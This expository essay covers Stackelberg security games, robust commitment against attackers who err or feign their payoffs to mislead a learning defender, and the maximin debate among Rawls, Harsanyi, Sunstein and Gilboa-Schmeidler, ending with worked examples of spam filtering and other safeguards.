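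In the numerical example, the attacker has four actions and the defender has three. The defender's maximin strategy uses her first action 61 percent of the time and her third 39 percent, which guarantees her a payoff of −33.48. The attacker's third action is largely what holds her to that level, but it can leave him with −77. If he insists on at least about −53.9, he can't use it all the time. She can then change her mixture to 54 and 46 percent, which raises her guarantee to about −31.73.

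The gain is small in a game where her payoffs range from −90 to 85. It also depends on him insisting on his minimum whatever she does. The −77 occurs only if she uses her second action, which neither of her mixtures includes. If he can observe her new mixture and cares only about his average payoff against it, his third action gives him about −18, far above his minimum. That action leaves her with about −34.1, less than maximin guaranteed, so this defence is worse than maximin against a partially malicious attacker who is watching her.

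### Attackers who do not respond exactly as predicted

Robust commitment as defined so far assumes that no type of attacker makes mistakes. But the 3/4 schedule in the guard game leaves an attacker who values A at 3 indifferent between the targets, and a strike on B would hurt the defender three times as much as one on A. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this fragility is typical. If both sides' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the defender has a single best commitment, which either involves no randomising or leaves the attacker another best response that is worse for the defender. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because all of the attacker's best responses hurt the defender equally.

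*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) distinguishes the optimistic value of a game, where the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, from the pessimistic value, where he breaks them against her. Both are −1/4 in the guard game, but a defender who plans for the pessimistic case can only approach that payoff, and she can't determine from these values how far below 3/4 to stay. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) extends the pessimistic case to several followers who may settle on any of several equilibria, and has the leader plan for the worst one.

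*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker may pick any action whose expected payoff is less than a margin δ below his best. The leader plans for whichever of those actions hurts her most. She doesn't need to know why he seems to depart from his best response. He may be careless or have misjudged her schedule, or she may have misjudged his payoffs. If he maximizes his true expected payoff and her estimate for each action is off by at most ε, his choice will look at most 2ε worse than his best under her estimates.

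In the guard game, he might strike B once *p* exceeds (3 − δ)/4. She should guard A exactly that often, for a guaranteed payoff of

−(1 + δ)/4,

until δ reaches 1 and she is down to the maximin payoff of −1/2. Suppose δ is 0.4. She guards A 65 percent of the time and loses at most 0.35 on average, compared with 0.5 under the coin toss and up to 0.75 under the 3/4 schedule. Gan, Han and colleagues prove that the guarantee never rises as δ grows, and that it falls all the way to the maximin payoff once δ is large enough to admit every action. They also construct a game in which the Stackelberg and maximin strategies both fall short of the robust one by at least a quarter of the payoff scale. The drawback is computation: in general, even finding a good approximation to the robust strategy is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method is known or expected.

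The defender could also model the attacker's mistakes. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) simulates a defender who places decoys in a computer network. The attacker prefers targets with higher payoffs but doesn't always choose the best one, and a single number measures how reliably he does so. A strategy designed for such an attacker did better than the Stackelberg strategy in all 144 cases tested, even though the defender had the wrong number in most of them.

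Ties explain most of this advantage. In one network, the Stackelberg strategy left the attacker indifferent between five machines. The defender's predicted payoff of −76.92 depended on him choosing the machine that suited her, but he spread his attacks over all five and she got about −77.4. With an older system for scoring the same vulnerabilities, the predicted payoff was about −63 and the actual one about −80. The Stackelberg strategy did slightly better only against attackers who put much of their effort into the single best target.

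In these simulations, a less rational attacker could do more damage than a perfectly rational one. In a smaller network, the defender's best possible payoff was −48.94 against a perfect best responder and −51.19 against a moderately irrational attacker. A perfectly rational attacker is therefore a poor model of the worst case unless his interests are directly opposed to the defender's.

The attacker's attitude to risk may be unknown too. In experiments using wildlife data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, Sinha found that more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and that the defender then had to move her patrols. Two poachers who want the same animals may therefore count as different types if one is more risk-averse than the other.

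### How sure the defender has to be

A robust commitment guarantees nothing against an attacker outside the uncertainty set. Suppose the defender in the guard game believes that A is worth at least 3 to him and guards it three-quarters of the time. She is right with probability *r*, and if she is wrong he strikes B. Her expected payoff is

*r*(−1/4) + (1 − *r*)(−3/4) = −3/4 + *r*/2.

This is better than the −1/2 from maximin only if *r* is above 1/2. In general, if she loses *g* when she is right, *w* when she is wrong and *m* under maximin, she should depart from maximin only if

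*r* > (*w* − *m*)/(*w* − *g*).

The same formula gives the thresholds already found in the deterrence and convoy examples.

| Example | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Maximin loss | *r* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard at A three-quarters of the time | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Same schedule, with attacks that cost 0.8 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Convoy almost always on the top road | 0.06 | 100 | 2.9 | 97 percent |

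In the guard game without attack costs, the threshold is 1/2 for every schedule based on a lower limit *a* above 1. If the defender guards A with probability *p*, she loses 1 − *p* when she is right about the limit and *p* when she is wrong, and these average 1/2. But a weaker claim is more likely to be true. Suppose she is 60 percent sure that A is worth at least 3 to the attacker and 90 percent sure that it is worth at least 2. She loses 0.45 on average if she guards A three-quarters of the time, but only about 0.37 if she guards it two-thirds of the time. Both schedules are better than the coin toss, and the one based on the weaker claim is better.

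If she can't estimate *r*, she could instead limit her regret, which is how much worse she does than she could have done had she known his type. And if her confidence is based on past strikes on A, he may have made some of them to get her to leave B open.

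## Adversaries who disguise their aims

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can try to infer them by posting a series of schedules and seeing which target he strikes under each. If his choices reflect his true payoffs, she can learn her best Stackelberg commitment and do better than maximin. But he may realise that she is learning from him and choose targets to mislead her.

### How a defender learns

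In the guard game, suppose she knows that B is worth 1 to the attacker but not what A is worth. The point at which he switches from A to B reveals it. If he strikes A under the 60 percent schedule and B under the 80 percent schedule, he switches somewhere in between. By testing the middle of the remaining range each time, she can locate the switch to within a thousandth after eight more strikes. A switch at 75 percent means that A is worth 3 to him, and she can then use her Stackelberg schedule. (Each test takes a while, because he needs time to observe the new percentages.)

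*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for larger security games in which the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, whereas in the best earlier method it grew with the cube of that number. Most of this research assumes a myopic attacker, who picks the best target that day and ignores how his choice will affect the defender's later schedules.

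### Imitating another type

The attacker in Gan and colleagues' second example looks further ahead. He values A at 3 but switches to B as soon as she guards A more than half the time, as if A were worth only 1 to him. She concludes that he values the targets equally, so she commits to the coin toss. He then strikes A. She expects this, because an attacker who valued both at 1 would be indifferent and might strike either.

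| | What she learns A is worth | Chance that the guard is at A | Defender's payoff | Attacker's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He answers honestly | 3 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| He pretends | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 |

The attacker doubles both his payoff and the defender's loss by pretending to be another type, which Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) call imitative deception in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*. More data won't expose him, since he does exactly what a real attacker of that type would do. The defender ends up with her maximin strategy, which she could have computed without observing anyone.

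His best lie is to pretend to be the zero-sum type, for whom A is worth 1. If he pretends that A is worth some α above 1, she guards it with probability α/(1 + α), and striking it really earns him 3/(1 + α), which falls as α rises. If he pretends that A is worth less than 1, she concludes that he prefers B and guards B more than half the time. To keep up the lie he then has to strike B, which earns him less than 1/2.

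### Why the best lie leads to maximin

Gan and colleagues prove that this result extends from the guard game to every security game in which each guard can cover any single target. In all of these games, leading the defender to play a maximin strategy is one of the attacker's best deceptions.

1. Whichever type he imitates, the schedule she learns promises her at least her security level, as any best commitment does.
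2. The target he ends up striking must therefore have enough coverage to give her that payoff.
3. She has a maximin strategy that gives every target exactly that much coverage, or none if she would get at least the security level there anyway. So no lie can leave the target he strikes more exposed than this strategy does, and under it he can strike whichever target he likes best.

The attacker still needs a type to imitate. If the defender's maximin strategy guards every target with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, all strikes hurt her equally. The zero-sum type is then indifferent between targets, so an attacker imitating it can strike his favourite without giving himself away. Gan and colleagues prove in their second theorem that, in this case, pretending to be the zero-sum type is one of his best lies, and that every other best lie also leads the defender to play maximin.

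When maximin leaves a target unguarded, the attacker may need a different disguise. Suppose the guard game has a third target, C, which is worth 5 to him, while she loses only 0.2 if he strikes it successfully. Maximin still splits the guard between A and B, leaving C unguarded. A zero-sum attacker would never strike C, but one who valued it at 1/2 and the others at 1 would be indifferent between all three. By imitating that type, the real attacker gets the full 5 from C, compared with about 1.9 if he is honest. Her loss rises from 0.075 to 0.2, still well below her worst-case loss of 0.5 under maximin.

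### What deception cannot take away

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in every Stackelberg game with finitely many actions, the follower can induce an outcome by deceiving the leader if and only if that outcome gives the leader at least her security level. An outcome here is a strategy for the leader together with the follower's response to it.

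He can't push her below her security level, because she would then commit to maximin instead. To get any outcome at or above that level, he could respond as he wishes to the strategy he wants her to choose, and respond to every other strategy with whatever hurts her most. She can't expect more than her security level from any other strategy, so she chooses the one he wants. This behaviour might give him away, since there may be no payoffs that would explain it. Birmpas and colleagues' main contribution is to show that he can always construct fake payoffs that lead her to the same outcome, and that he can compute them quickly.

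He can take a lot from her this way. Here is one of their examples, with numbers filled in:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 0.01 |

The leader gets a positive payoff only when she plays Top and the follower plays Left. The follower always gets 0.01 from Right, so he is willing to play Left as long as she plays Bottom at least 1 percent of the time. If she knows this, she plays Top 99 percent of the time and gets 0.99, while he gets 0.01. If he convinces her that Right is worth 0.99 to him, she has to play Bottom 99 percent of the time to keep him on Left. She then gets 0.01 and he gets 0.99. Her security level is 0, and he can push her payoff as close to it as he likes.

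The defender's security level depends only on her own payoffs, so the adversary cannot change it by lying. Any payoff above that level depends on what she believes about him, and if her beliefs come only from his behaviour, he can choose them by choosing how to behave.

### Committing to a policy

So far the defender has acted on whatever she learned, which Gan and colleagues argue is a mistake. She could instead commit to a policy, a rule that the attacker knows and that assigns a schedule to each attacker type she might learn.

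Suppose A is worth either 3 or 1 to the attacker, and B is worth 1. If the defender concludes that A is worth 3, she guards it on 75 percent of days, as before. If she concludes that it is worth 1, she guards A on 50 percent of days and B on 49 percent, and leaves both unguarded on the other 1 percent. An attacker who values both targets at 1 then expects 0.50 from A and 0.51 from B, so he strikes B. An attacker who values A at 3 but pretends to value it at 1 must also strike B to keep up the pretense, so he too expects 0.51 (which Gan and colleagues round to 1/2). He would expect 0.75 if he were honest, so he has no reason to pretend.

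| What A is really worth to him | Her payoff if she trusts what she learns | Her payoff under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.51 |

The defender recovers everything she had lost to the lie, but loses an extra 0.01 against an attacker who really is zero-sum. Gan and colleagues also mention lowering coverage of B by one percentage point whatever she learns. An honest attacker who valued A at 3 would then face coverage of 75 percent on A and 24 percent on B. He would slightly prefer B, and she would lose 0.76.

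The defender loses hardly anything by steering a zero-sum attacker to B, because he hurts her equally wherever he strikes. If the attacker might also value A at 2, one who values it at 3 can imitate that type instead. She would then guard A two-thirds of the time, and he would get 1 rather than 0.75. To prevent this, she would have to steer the type that values A at 2 towards B, and she would lose 2/3 instead of 1/3 whenever she met a real attacker of that type. She might do better to tolerate this lie, which only raises her loss from 1/4 to 1/3. The closer the imitated type is to zero-sum, the more a trusting defender loses to the lie, but the less she gives up by preventing it.

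### Finding the best policy

No policy can give the defender more than her security level against a real zero-sum attacker, so if policies were scored by their payoff against the worst attacker type, trusting the attacker would already be optimal. Gan and colleagues instead divide what she gets against each type by what she would have got if he had been honest, and score the policy by its lowest ratio. They first shift the payoffs so that none is negative. If we add 1 to all her payoffs in the guard game, the trusting policy scores 0.50/0.75, or about 0.67, and the policy with the day off scores 0.49/0.50, or 0.98.

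The algorithm checks whether any policy can reach a given score, then raises or lowers the score and tries again. It goes through the attacker types one at a time, starting with those that would give the defender the highest payoff if they were honest. For each type, it finds the lightest coverage of each target that still gives the defender the required share of her honest payoff and doesn't tempt any earlier type to imitate this one. The type then attacks its preferred target under that coverage. If the resulting policy misses the score, no policy can reach it. Under the policies the algorithm finds, every type does best by being honest. With 5,000 types and 500 targets, the computation took about eight minutes. In general Stackelberg games, the same problem is NP-hard.

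The experiments used randomly generated games, for example with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 attacker types. When all the types were random, the loss from ignoring manipulation appeared to be "very marginal". When the researchers always included a zero-sum type, who wants only the defender's loss, the best policy did much better than trusting the attacker and sometimes gave her nearly what she would have got from an honest attacker. So the policy matters most when the attacker can plausibly claim to be zero-sum, which is probably not hard for professional attackers.

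Gan and colleagues suggest a simpler policy for a defender who can't list the attacker's types. When the type she has learned is indifferent between several targets, she randomises which of them she steers him to, favouring those where she loses least. In the experiments, this usually did better than trusting him but worse than the best policy. It wouldn't stop the liar in the guard game, because he would still average 1 if she steered him to A half the time and B half the time, compared with 0.75 if he were honest.

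Gan, Xu and colleagues give the defender a probability for each type and judge policies by their average payoff. In their example, a ranger patrols one of two areas. She gets 1 for protecting the area a poacher enters (0.99 if it is the second area) and −1 if she is in the wrong one. Half the time, black-market prices make the first area much more valuable to him, and otherwise he values the two equally. If he were honest about his type, she would average 0.25. If she trusts him and he lies, she gets 0, which is also what she would get from the best single schedule chosen without learning his type. By steering the indifferent type to the second area, she averages 0.2475. Even approximating the best policy of this kind is NP-hard when there are many types. But a linear program can find the best policy if she can also randomise over how she responds to each type and requires that honesty be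 optimal for all of them.

### Attackers who drop the pretence

These results all assume that the attacker keeps acting as the type he imitates after the defender settles on a schedule. If he doesn't, the policy with the day off no longer works. He could pretend to value both targets equally until she adopts the 50 and 49 percent schedule, then strike A for an expected payoff of 1.5.

By disguising his aims, the attacker can even push the defender's loss above her security level. If he acts for long enough as though B were worth nine times as much as A, she will guard B on 90 percent of days. If he then strikes A, he gains 2.7 on average and she loses 0.9, whereas tossing a coin to choose which target to guard would have limited her average loss to 0.5. Gan and colleagues set this possibility aside, partly because a change in his behaviour would alert her to the manipulation. But if an alerted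 defender goes back to tossing a coin, he will get 1.5 a day from then on, as much as the best sustained lie would have given him. He is restrained instead by the build-up, when he has to keep striking B while she guards it heavily.

She could also make her policy depend on everything he does, including any later change. For example, she could announce that if he ever strikes A under the 50 and 49 percent schedule, she will guard it three-quarters of the time from then on. Dropping the pretence would then earn him 1.5 once and 0.75 a day afterwards.

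### Impatient attackers

Lying during the learning period greatly reduces the attacker's payoff in that period. When the defender tests the 60 percent schedule, an attacker who values A at 3 gives up half his expected payoff that day by striking B. Gan and colleagues leave out this loss because they expect the defender to learn quickly and the resulting schedule to last.

Haghtalab and colleagues show how a defender can exploit the cost by learning slowly. They assume that the attacker values each round's payoff at only γ times the previous round's, where γ is less than 1, because he is impatient or may not be around for long. If she waits *D* rounds before using anything she observes, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, he will never sacrifice more in a round than

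ε = γ^*D*/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, ε is about 0.05. In the guard game, where his largest payoff is 3, he would then give up at most about 0.15 to mislead her, so he can lower his apparent switching point from 75 percent to no less than about 71 percent. If she guards A that often, she loses about 0.29 on average, which is close to the 0.25 she would lose against an honest attacker and well below the 0.5 she would lose under maximin.

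This defence depends heavily on his patience. If γ is 0.99, she needs a delay of about 750 rounds for the same assurance, or more than two years if each round is a day. A thief who expects to be caught within weeks may not think it worth misleading her, but an intelligence service might.

The attacker also has to know the defender's payoffs to choose the right lie. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) shows that a follower who knows the leader's payoffs can steer her, as she learns, to an outcome he prefers, even if she observes only her own rewards. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), the follower doesn't know the leader's payoffs at first and has to explore to find his best lie.

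### Lies that help the defender

When interests partly coincide, deception may do no harm. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets −3 and the other gets 0. An honest follower always defects, so the leader defects too, and each gets −2. Now suppose the follower pretends that, if she is certain to cooperate, he is just as happy to cooperate as to defect. She commits to cooperating, he keeps up the pretence by cooperating as well, and each gets −1. (Gan, Xu and colleagues, who give this example, have him claim to like mutual cooperation even more. If she can randomise, that goes too far, because she could then cooperate only half the time and he would be back at −2.)

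This is the follower's best lie, and it leaves the leader with a payoff 1 above her security level. So outside security games, the best deception need not lead to maximin. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) gives another case where the follower's manipulation happens to correct a bias in the leader's estimates.

In Gan, Xu and colleagues' random games, even a leader who naively trusted a deceitful follower usually did almost as well as she would have with an honest one. The researchers suggest this is because the lies that helped her offset the lies that hurt her. Deception made the most difference when the payoffs were about halfway between unrelated and zero-sum, and it did more harm as the number of possible follower types grew. These results are only mildly reassuring for security, where a successful attack always helps the attacker and hurts the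 defender.

### Whether learning is worth it

Economists have shown that a seller who repeatedly meets the same patient buyer can't profit from learning what he would pay if he knows he is being studied. She can't do better than to charge the best single price every time, because if she cut the price after a refusal, he would refuse in order to get the cut. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* that pricing is an anomaly. They prove that in Stackelberg games with random payoffs, the probability that a leader can profit from learning approaches one as the number of follower types grows. The follower in their model is fully strategic and as patient as the leader.

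Their leader has a probability for each type and wants a high average payoff. They contrast this with earlier work in which the leader maximised her worst-case payoff and learning generally didn't help. The same difference appears in the guard game, where the policy with the day off raises the guard's average payoff if she thinks there is more than about a 4 percent chance that the attacker values A at 3. But if she cares only about the worst type she might face, the policy makes her slightly worse off, because her worst-case payoff falls from −0.50 to −0.51.

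Albert and colleagues also assume that the leader can commit to her policy. If she can't, the follower has reason to hide what he knows, as when a factory underproduces so that the planners won't raise its quota. In the guard game, once the defender was convinced that the attacker was the zero-sum type, she would want to cancel the guard's day off and put him back at B. If the attacker who values A at 3 expected her to do that, he would go back to pretending.

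## Choosing without probabilities when losses may be catastrophic

A defender may have no probabilities worth using if everything she knows about an attacker comes from behaviour he may have faked, or if nobody has ever tried the attack she fears. Some philosophers think maximin can then be rational because she knows so little and could lose so much. They think this holds even if the adversary bears her no malice or there is no adversary.

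### Rawls's three conditions

The best-known version is in the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. Rawls concluded that they would reason much as maximin requires and choose principles that make the worst-off as well off as possible. Someone would choose the same principles if her enemy were going to assign her place. But the people Rawls imagined have no such enemy, and he thought they should not reason from a false premise, so they need another reason to plan for the worst.

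Rawls agreed that maximin is a poor rule in general. He thought it plausible under three conditions, which he borrowed from the economist William Fellner:

1. The person choosing has no reliable probabilities for what might happen.
2. She cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
3. The other options could have outcomes that she can hardly accept.

The table shows Rawls's own illustration, in dollars, with names added.

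| | Bad times | Fair times | Good times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady plan | 500 | 600 | 800 |
| Bold plan | −700 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Bolder plan | −800 | 700 | 1,400 |

Maximin selects the steady plan, which guarantees $500. If fair and good times are equally likely, the bolder plan pays more on average when the chance of bad times is below about 21 percent. The steady plan is still sensible for someone who can't estimate that chance, would benefit little from an extra $900, and would be ruined by a loss of $800. The case for it weakens if any one of these conditions fails. Rawls thought the argument was strongest when all three held to the highest degree.

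### A precautionary principle

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for environmental policy. Under this principle, policymakers should take precautions against the worst outcome when all three conditions hold. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, retells Gardiner's opening example. One option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely you are to be shot, the extra $50 hardly seems worth the risk.

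Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. Otherwise, anyone could demand precautions from a maximin decision-maker by imagining a disaster. But this requirement is hard to reconcile with the condition that there are no reliable probabilities because, as Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged it to be very unlikely. A defender therefore has to know enough to separate credible threats from fanciful ones, even if she can't assign probabilities to the credible ones.

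Gardiner's examples were climate change and genetically modified crops. He argued that the harm from climate change is uncertain and possibly catastrophic, while the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein doubts that anyone can care so little about that cost, since higher energy prices would probably increase poverty and unemployment, and he thinks the example of modified crops is less convincing now than when Gardiner used it. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges the claim that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions even about environmental cases, and argues that a few different precautionary practices match them better.

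Deciding whether to avoid a possible catastrophe is difficult when avoiding it means giving up a lot. In such cases, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the chooser gives up by avoiding it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first option, which makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but perhaps not otherwise.

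This comparison uses no explicit probabilities, though it may imply some. If both options have their worst outcomes in the same circumstances, the one that pays 15 or −6 is better on average unless the probability of those circumstances is above 5/6. So someone who turns it down is acting as though those circumstances were very likely, at least if the numbers measure how much she values the outcomes.

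### Harsanyi's objection

John Harsanyi defended maximin in unprofitable games but strongly opposed it as a general rule. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines a New Yorker who is offered a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago, which she can take only if she flies there the next day. Since dying in a plane crash is worse than having a dull job, maximin requires her to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street or get married.

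Harsanyi argues that maximin violates continuity. As the chance of a plane crash shrinks towards zero, its influence on the decision should shrink too, but maximin gives the crash full weight until its chance is exactly zero. Suppose someone would have to fly to take a job in Chicago, which is worth 10 units of utility more to her than a job in New York, and dying would mean a loss of 1,000,000 units. Flying then has the higher expected utility if the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 100,000.

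Rawls's conditions exclude this example, because the New Yorker can look up how often planes crash and cares a great deal about having a better job. Only the condition about unacceptable outcomes holds. Rawls himself gave a harder case, in which one option pays 0 or *n* and the other pays 1/*n* or 1. Maximin selects the second for every *n* above 1, so when *n* is 1,000 it gives up a possible gain of 999 to guarantee a thousandth. Rawls accepted that this becomes irrational at some point, but he did not think that such choices would arise in designing a society. His conditions also exclude this case, because a payoff of 0 is not a disaster and a gain of 999 is worth having.

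In 1974, Rawls also replied that maximin was meant for large-scale questions, not small ones such as how a doctor should treat her patients. Harsanyi thought this was a very poor defence, because his examples would work just as well with hundreds of thousands of patients. The three conditions give a better reason to set aside many of Harsanyi's examples, since they concern what the chooser knows and values, and whether a decision meets them doesn't depend on its size.

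Harsanyi accepts that maximin is sometimes reasonable, but he thinks this is so only when its expected utility is at or near the highest available. His defence of maximin in unprofitable games fits this view, because it earns as much there as the equilibrium strategy. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, finds the rule attractive in four situations. Two of them also fit Harsanyi's view: the worst case is very bad and fairly likely, or it is unlikely but so bad that avoiding it is still worthwhile. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same precautions in both. The other two situations are "fat tails", in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and a complete lack of probabilities.

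Harsanyi denies one of Rawls's three conditions, that a chooser may have no probabilities to rely on. He offers a choice between two free bets, one paying $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and the other paying $100 if the candidate loses. It would be silly to refuse both. Someone who takes the bet on a win treats its probability as at least 1/2, and someone who takes the other treats it as at most 1/2. Harsanyi concludes that a rational person can't avoid using probabilities, and that someone who follows maximin in effect gives the worst outcome a probability of one or nearly one.

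That last claim is too strong for a single decision, because staying in New York makes sense at any crash probability above 1 in 100,000. But someone who would refuse to fly however good the job was would be acting as if the crash were almost certain.

Sunstein replies that a choice may reveal a probability without giving anyone a reason to rely on it. An observer could infer probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. Similarly, if an urn holds 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions, a bet on blue gives no evidence about the proportions. On this view, Rawls's condition is about evidence, so it can hold even if every choice implies a probability. Harsanyi would still ask what rule someone should use instead of their best guess, since he thinks the only alternatives belong to the maximin family and lead to absurd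 decisions.

### Holding more than one probability distribution

A defender can also work with a range of probabilities, and an experiment with bets suggests that people do. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls each, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with red and black balls in unknown proportions. With either urn, people typically don't care whether they bet on red or black, but they would rather bet on the urn with the known mix.

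No single probability fits these choices. Someone who prefers a known 50 percent chance to a bet on black from the unknown urn must think black has a probability below 1/2. If she also prefers it to a bet on red, she must think the same of red, and the two probabilities can't then add up to one. Harsanyi's election bets don't expose this problem because they don't include a bet with known odds as a third choice.

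Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1989, explain these choices with a set of probability distributions, *C*. The agent works out the expected payoff of each option under every distribution in *C*, and judges the option by the lowest. If E_*P* is the average under the distribution *P*, and *d*(*x*) is the payoff from the option *x*, which depends on what happens, she chooses *x* to reach

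max over *x* of [ min over *P* in *C* of E_*P*(*d*(*x*)) ].

Suppose she thinks that between 30 and 70 percent of the balls in the unknown urn are black, and she values money in proportion to its amount. A $100 bet on either colour from that urn is then worth $30 to her, while the same bet on the known urn is worth $50.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent's preferences satisfy five axioms if and only if she chooses in this way for some measure of payoffs and some set *C*. In these axioms, mixing two options means choosing between them by a lottery with known odds.

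- **Order.** She can compare any two options, and if she likes one at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
- **Certainty-independence.** If she prefers *f* to *g*, she still does after mixing both, in the same proportions, with a payoff that is the same whatever happens.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, a small enough chance of getting *h* in place of *f* doesn't make her prefer *g*. Nor does a small enough chance of *f* make *h* better than *g*.
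- **Monotonicity.** If *f* is at least as good as *g* whatever happens, she likes it at least as much.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If she is indifferent between *f* and *g*, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

(With a sixth axiom, that she isn't indifferent between all options, her preferences determine *C* uniquely.)

Ordinary expected-utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, which allows mixing with any option. Under that axiom, an agent who values a bet on red and a bet on black at $30 each would have to value a coin toss between them at $30 too. But the coin toss wins half the time whatever is in the urn, so it is worth $50 to her. A maximin defender in the guard game violates the stronger axiom in the same way, but she satisfies all five of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.

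Expected utility and maximin are the two extremes of this rule. If *C* contains a single distribution, the agent maximises expected payoff under that distribution. If *C* contains every distribution, it includes one that makes an option's worst outcome certain. No expected payoff can be lower than the payoff from that outcome, so the agent judges each option by its worst case, as maximin requires.

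The New Yorker falls in between. If she knows only that the chance of a crash is at most 1 in a million, the lowest expected payoff from flying is about 10 − 1 = 9, and she takes the Chicago job. If she can't rule out a chance of 1 in 10,000, the lowest expected payoff is about −90, and she stays in New York. Her choice now depends on the highest crash probability she takes seriously, not merely on whether a crash is possible.

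Her set may also lead to maximin even if it doesn't contain every distribution. Suppose the attacker in the guard game isn't watching the defender. If she thinks the chance that he will strike A is between 60 and 80 percent, she should always guard A, for an expected loss of at most 0.4. If she thinks it is between 40 and 80 percent, she should toss a coin. Whenever her range includes 50 percent, the best expected payoff she can guarantee is −1/2, the same as under maximin.

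Seen this way, Harsanyi and Rawls disagree about how large the set of distributions should be. Harsanyi wants only one, while the people in Rawls's original position know so little that they might admit nearly all of them. Gardiner's realism requirement removes the distributions under which far-fetched disasters are likely. The theorem can't settle the disagreement, because it recovers the set from the agent's preferences and doesn't determine which set she should have. Sunstein thinks that regulators having no probabilities at all is "pretty rare", and that they can more often give bounds, such as between 1 and 5 percent. If he is right, the set should usually be much smaller than maximin assumes.

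The formula also helps answer a common complaint from economists that maximin makes sense only for someone infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein rejects the complaint because it presupposes known probabilities. An agent who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can be risk-neutral, valuing every gamble with known odds at its average payoff, and still use maximin when she knows nothing about the odds.

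*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) compares this dislike of unknown odds with risk-avoidance, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. It concludes that risk-avoidance is the better basis for Rawls's principle of justice and the precautionary principle. If so, learning the probability of a catastrophe might not remove the reason for special caution.

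A stricter rule gives the probability of catastrophe priority over everything else. On one version, an option that makes catastrophe more likely is unacceptable, and if two options make it equally likely, neither is ruled out. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that this rule conflicts with the very mild requirement that, when swapping the chances of a good and a less good outcome improves an option, only the improved version should be acceptable of the two. Suppose two options carry the same 1 percent chance of disaster and otherwise pay $100 or $10, but the first is more likely to pay $100. The strict rule allows either, although the first is plainly better.

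Defenders of precaution could drop the clause about equal chances. Stewart's second result covers a version without it, but assumes a weak form of continuity instead. An agent who maximises her lowest expected payoff doesn't need the clause, because she still counts the other outcomes when the chances of disaster are equal.

### A spam filter, a bank and a weapons safeguard

Rawls's conditions apply to particular decisions, so two safeguards in the same organisation may get different answers.

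| Decision | No reliable probabilities? | Little to gain above the minimum? | Unacceptable outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering spam | No | No | No |
| Blocking ordinary payment fraud | In part | No | No |
| Protecting the bank's own transfer system | Largely | Yes, if the check is cheap | Yes |
| Refusing instructions for mass-casualty weapons | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing all questions about biology | Largely | No | Yes, with or without the refusals |

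A spam filter handles so many messages that its operator can measure how often each kind is spam, and measure again when spammers change their methods. Suppose delivering a wanted message is worth 1, delivering spam is worth −2, and blocking either is worth 0. Maximin blocks every message because any of them might be spam, so it gives up all the benefit of email to avoid a nuisance. Delivering a message is better on average than blocking it if the chance that it is spam is below 1/3. If the operator knows only that the chance is between 10 and 20 percent, the lowest expected payoff from delivering it is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so she should still deliver it.

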